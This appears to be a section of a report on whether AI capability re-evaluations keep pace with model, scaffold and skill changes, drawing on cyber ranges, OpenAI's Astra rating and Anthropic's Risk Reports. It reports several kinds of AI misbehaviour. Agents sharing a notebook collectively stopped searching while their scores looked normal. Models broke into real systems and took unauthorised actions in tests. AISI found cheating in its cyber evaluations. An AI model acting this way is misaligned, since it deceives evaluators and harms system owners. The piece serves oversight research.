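Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or add safeguards to the copies. The developer can still test its own copy and may learn that the model is more dangerous than expected, but by then other people may have been adding tools and skills to their copies for years.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, a type of attack that first becomes possible with a closed model in March will be possible with a downloadable one by September or October. The closed model's developer can watch for the attack and ban accounts until then, but afterwards attackers can use the downloadable model instead. Testing every six months would produce the next result at about the time attackers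 gain that option.

Epoch AI's estimate measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, but an agent's abilities also depend on what surrounds the model. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million improved results by as much as about 13 months of model progress, roughly twice the gap. Open-weight models may gain less from a larger budget than the leading models did. But an attacker with an open-weight model and plenty of computing power could still match a closed model's low-budget test result sooner than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Skills could also shorten the delay, because a weaker model can use a skill that a stronger one wrote.

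Monitoring a closed model can give early warning of what open models may soon do. If the developer sees customers' agents combining skills into a new kind of attack, it can tell software makers and security agencies while the best downloadable models are still some months behind. This works only if someone tries the attack where the developer can see it, and an attacker who expects monitoring has good reason to use an open model from the start, even a weaker one.

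### Changes that leave no record

People who want to study these changes often lack the records. Zara's log covered its code but not settings stored elsewhere. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. The copies Xiong and Zhang saved are now the main evidence for what the collection contained in March.

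*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes better records at the design company MewDesign, which ties every approval and test result for its coding agents' work to one exact version of the code. In one case, the code changed after approval, and the system did not reuse the earlier test results. This is the company's own account of a small number of software changes, and the tests concern whether the product works. The warehouse company could apply the same rule by recording Tern's model version, scaffold, skills, token budget and permissions with each test, and treating the result as out of date when any of them changed.

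Tern has 140 skills and a library that 300 agents share, so its test result might then expire every day. The company would have to decide which changes are too small to matter, much as developers do now with their own models. It would at least know what had changed since the last test, whereas an attacker running a downloaded model would have no reason to keep a record of changes or show it to anyone.

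## How quickly past re-evaluations were done and what they found

Developers and government testers publish some of the dates of their tests. These dates show how long people took to notice a change, test for it, act on the result and tell the public. Some decisions took days, but some problems went unnoticed for months.

The oldest case is the round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. At tenfold yearly growth, agents would gain about 0.03 doublings in three days, a tiny part of a two-doubling margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, which seems right for the delay alone. But weak elicitation in the same tests could have hidden much more than three days of growth.

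### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical capability for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had run the tests over the previous few days and reached their conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

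Confirming the rating took until 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra's training data had included some of the test material, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found working attacks on both.

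By then OpenAI also believed that its safeguards were strong enough for a release. This was 26 days after the first conclusion, close to the month that the safety-margin formula allowed for a response. But Astra was not yet on sale. If customers had already been using the model when OpenAI found the capability, they could have spent those 26 days building better agents on it under the old safeguards.

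Results from outside evaluations were less uniform. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, Elite, so a developer that looked only at that group would have seen no change.

### AISI's hacking ranges

AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

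*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a newer saved version of its weights) completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier checkpoint's result, but the later checkpoint also completed an industrial range that no earlier model had completed. Anyone who knew only the model's name might have assumed that the first result still applied.

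AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI published results showing that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the first success came the first time AISI used the range.

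A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models started on a machine outside the protected network, and should have had to break into one of the company's outward-facing computers first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside. They could reach protected services directly, though they still had no passwords. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside, but weak evidence that they could have got in. The error can't fully explain their success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions next time.

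AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Those conditions matter a lot for judging whether a company is safe today, but less for testing what the models can do.

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the model's tests to 10–13 November, about seven months after the first success on The Last Ones. Progress outpaced AISI's forecasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking time horizons were doubling every eight months. It cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Over six months, the first estimate implies growth of 1.7 times and the second 2.4 times, so a developer that had based its safety margin on the first would have set it too low.

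All of these gains came from new models or new checkpoints, not from an old model that had picked up tools or skills, so Tern's developer can't use the ranges to tell how fast Tern is improving.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports found and missed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026 and its second 171 days later, on 14 August, within the six months its policy allows. METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May, 73 days after the first report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

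By then the argument was also out of date, because it covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier. Anthropic examined that model without waiting for the next scheduled report. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on 7 April, the same day as the model's system card (the developer's description of a new model and its tests).

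The 186-page August report covers the period up to 15 July and gives a frank account of Anthropic's own process failures. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the largest failure concerned the filters that block requests about biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on a system that about 50,000 contractors used to rate the models' answers, in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the filters would have caught.

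Anthropic later had a newer model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The February Risk Report was published while the filters were off, but it missed the fault because Anthropic had left the contractors' system out of the report's scope. Anthropic afterwards downgraded the report's verdict on known biological and chemical weapons.

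Another failure involved a small group of Claude agents that shared a notebook while looking for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent decided to stop searching for new techniques and wrote its decision in the notebook. Others read it and did the same. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the automated scores still looked normal for three days, until someone noticed slow progress and opened the notebook.

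This matters for testing agents like Tern because a shared store can spread a decision to hold back as easily as a useful skill. A tester who saw only the group's scores could mistake reluctance for a lack of ability. Reading the notebook would have shown which it was, so any test of a population should keep the agents' notes and have someone read them.

### A new rating for the same model

The August Risk Report also gave a released model a worse rating, without attributing the change to new weights. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 (2026) rated alignment risk, the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as "very low". The card's summary mistakenly gave the rating as "low" until 25 June. Fifty days after that correction, the Risk Report raised its rating for misalignment to "low". The new rating also covers an internal model called Model 2, but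 Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because another organisation's test environment had accidentally given them internet access. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and reported the cases on 30 July. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest case occurred in April and went undetected for about three months.

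The other group came from AISI, which deliberately gave models internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July. The models took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI reported this on 4 August, and Anthropic changed its rating ten days later, before seeing the transcripts.

The re-rating is only a partial precedent for Tern. The incidents mostly changed Anthropic's view of what Mythos 5 might choose to do, and nobody reran a dangerous-capability test on the model and got a higher score. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, senior staff argued on both sides of the decision. AISI's finding that unchanged models solved more tasks with larger token budgets is closer to what a retest of Tern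 might show.

### Where the time went

The table gives the main dates in the six cases. "Decision" means a rating, a release or a change of policy.

| Case | Change or event | Test or discovery | Decision | Public learned | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests | Three-month interval ended, 2024 | 3 days late | October 2024 | October 2024 | 3 days, to finish testing |
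| Astra's rating | New model | Early August 2026 | 6 August; confirmed by 1 September | 7 August | 26 days, to confirm |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | New model | 10–13 November 2026 | Release in mid-November | 1 December | 18 days, from test to publication |
| Biology filters off | May 2025 | April 2026 | By 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 11 months, to discovery |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Late July 2026 | By 14 August | 30 July | 3 months, to discovery |
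| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | 25–28 July 2026 | By 4 August | By 14 August | 4 August | 10 days, to the new rating |

The two longest delays came before anyone knew there was a problem. The causes were a setting and a badly configured test environment, both outside the model weights. OpenAI could decide quickly about Astra because its staff knew they had a new model and were already testing it. Tern's changes look more like the slow cases. If its developer tests only after noticing something, most of the delay may come before the test begins.

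### Frequent releases as a test schedule

The best reason to think that evaluation keeps pace is that developers now release models often. Each release brings a new round of tests, and testers can use current scaffolds and token budgets. If these rounds happen more often than a policy would require, the policy doesn't need to set an interval.

Anthropic's record supports this argument. By mid-August 2026 the company had introduced at least three major models that year: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 with its more restricted public version, Fable 5. It had published at least seven evaluations or risk analyses of them: three system cards, two Risk Reports, the Mythos Preview update, and the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published on 10 February. No more than 79 days passed between one document and the next. Opus 5 came after the August report's cut-off date.

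OpenAI moved at a similar speed, deploying a model about every two to three months. It deployed its first model with a High rating for cyberattacks in February, followed by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At tenfold yearly growth, the safety-margin formula required a test roughly every five months, so both companies were easily fast enough for their newest models.

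Evaluations tied to releases miss models that a company keeps for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 will stay internal. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The public learned about Model 2 through Anthropic's scheduled Risk Report, which is a good reason to keep a fixed schedule even when releases are frequent.

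### Older models and customers' agents

A developer can also learn about its older models by testing a new one. Suppose Tern's developer tests a stronger model in July with the best available scaffold, and it solves 27 of the 50 tasks. The March model would probably solve fewer with the same scaffold, so it is probably still below the threshold of 30. The February Risk Report used similar reasoning when it applied one argument to Opus 4.6 and every weaker Claude model.

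Now suppose the July model solves 38 tasks, which puts it over the threshold. Its score no longer gives a useful upper bound on the March model, which might solve 22 tasks with the new scaffold, or 32. Once the newest model becomes dangerous, the developer can't show that older models are safe by comparing them with it and has to test them directly. OpenAI reached that point for cyberattacks when it rated Astra Critical.

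Testers already re-evaluate some older models, largely as a by-product of testing new ones. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol beside those for Astra to show how much had changed. These comparisons were fresh tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its failures on Zero Energy are useful evidence that it had not caught up with Astra. A developer could do this routinely by including every model it still sells in each new round of tests. The comparisons for Astra went back only one generation, but a customer may keep using an old model for much longer.

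Even a full set of old models would leave out what customers have added. The nearest public case is ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's own product with a browser, a command line and access to users' data. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the product as High for biological and chemical risks at its July 2025 launch, although it had no definite evidence that the product had reached that level. OpenAI kept memory switched off at launch and said it might revisit that choice, so its launch tests could not have covered whatever memory would add.

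A US government team went back to ChatGPT agent after its release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws that let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using, with an attack that worked about half the time. The team was testing whether outsiders could hijack the agent, not what the agent could do to others. But it showed that a government team can examine a working agent as well as the model inside it.

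None of these cases involved testing a customer's agent, with its stored skills, for dangerous capabilities. Part of the difficulty is the number of agents. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate, about 15 systems a year, it would need about 20 years to study the 300 agents that share Tern's library.

### What a test costs

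The published costs are low and mostly cover running tests. The median run of Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven with GPT-6 Astra come to about $6,700. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, so twelve in a row would have taken nearly eight days. AISI tested the model within four days, presumably by doing several runs at once.

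People's time is harder to price. SpecterOps, a security company, helped AISI during its five months of building, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Published accounts of the work don't include the total bill or the number of staff, and OpenAI gives neither for its tests of Astra. The $6,700 is therefore a fair guide to the cost of repeating an evaluation, but a poor one for a first evaluation. If the warehouse company agreed, a developer could run a copy of Tern through an existing range a dozen times for a few thousand dollars.

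Automation speeds up running tests much more than designing them. Once a model solves a range every time, testers can use that range to measure the next model's improvement only in speed and cost. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench raises the same problem, and Anthropic's best automated tests of research ability have also reached their limit. If every hard range takes five months to build and OpenAI releases a model every two or three months, testers will sometimes have no range ready that is hard enough.

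Evaluators also have to check whether an agent solved a task fairly, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI has released one tool that helps people follow an agent's work and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. In response to the summer's incidents, AISI and Anthropic have both tightened security around their tests, because a model that can break into real systems may do so during one.

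AI can also speed up the review of results. Claude noted its conflict of interest, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report in 24 minutes, and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but indicated that it would have needed more time to address the first two in detail.
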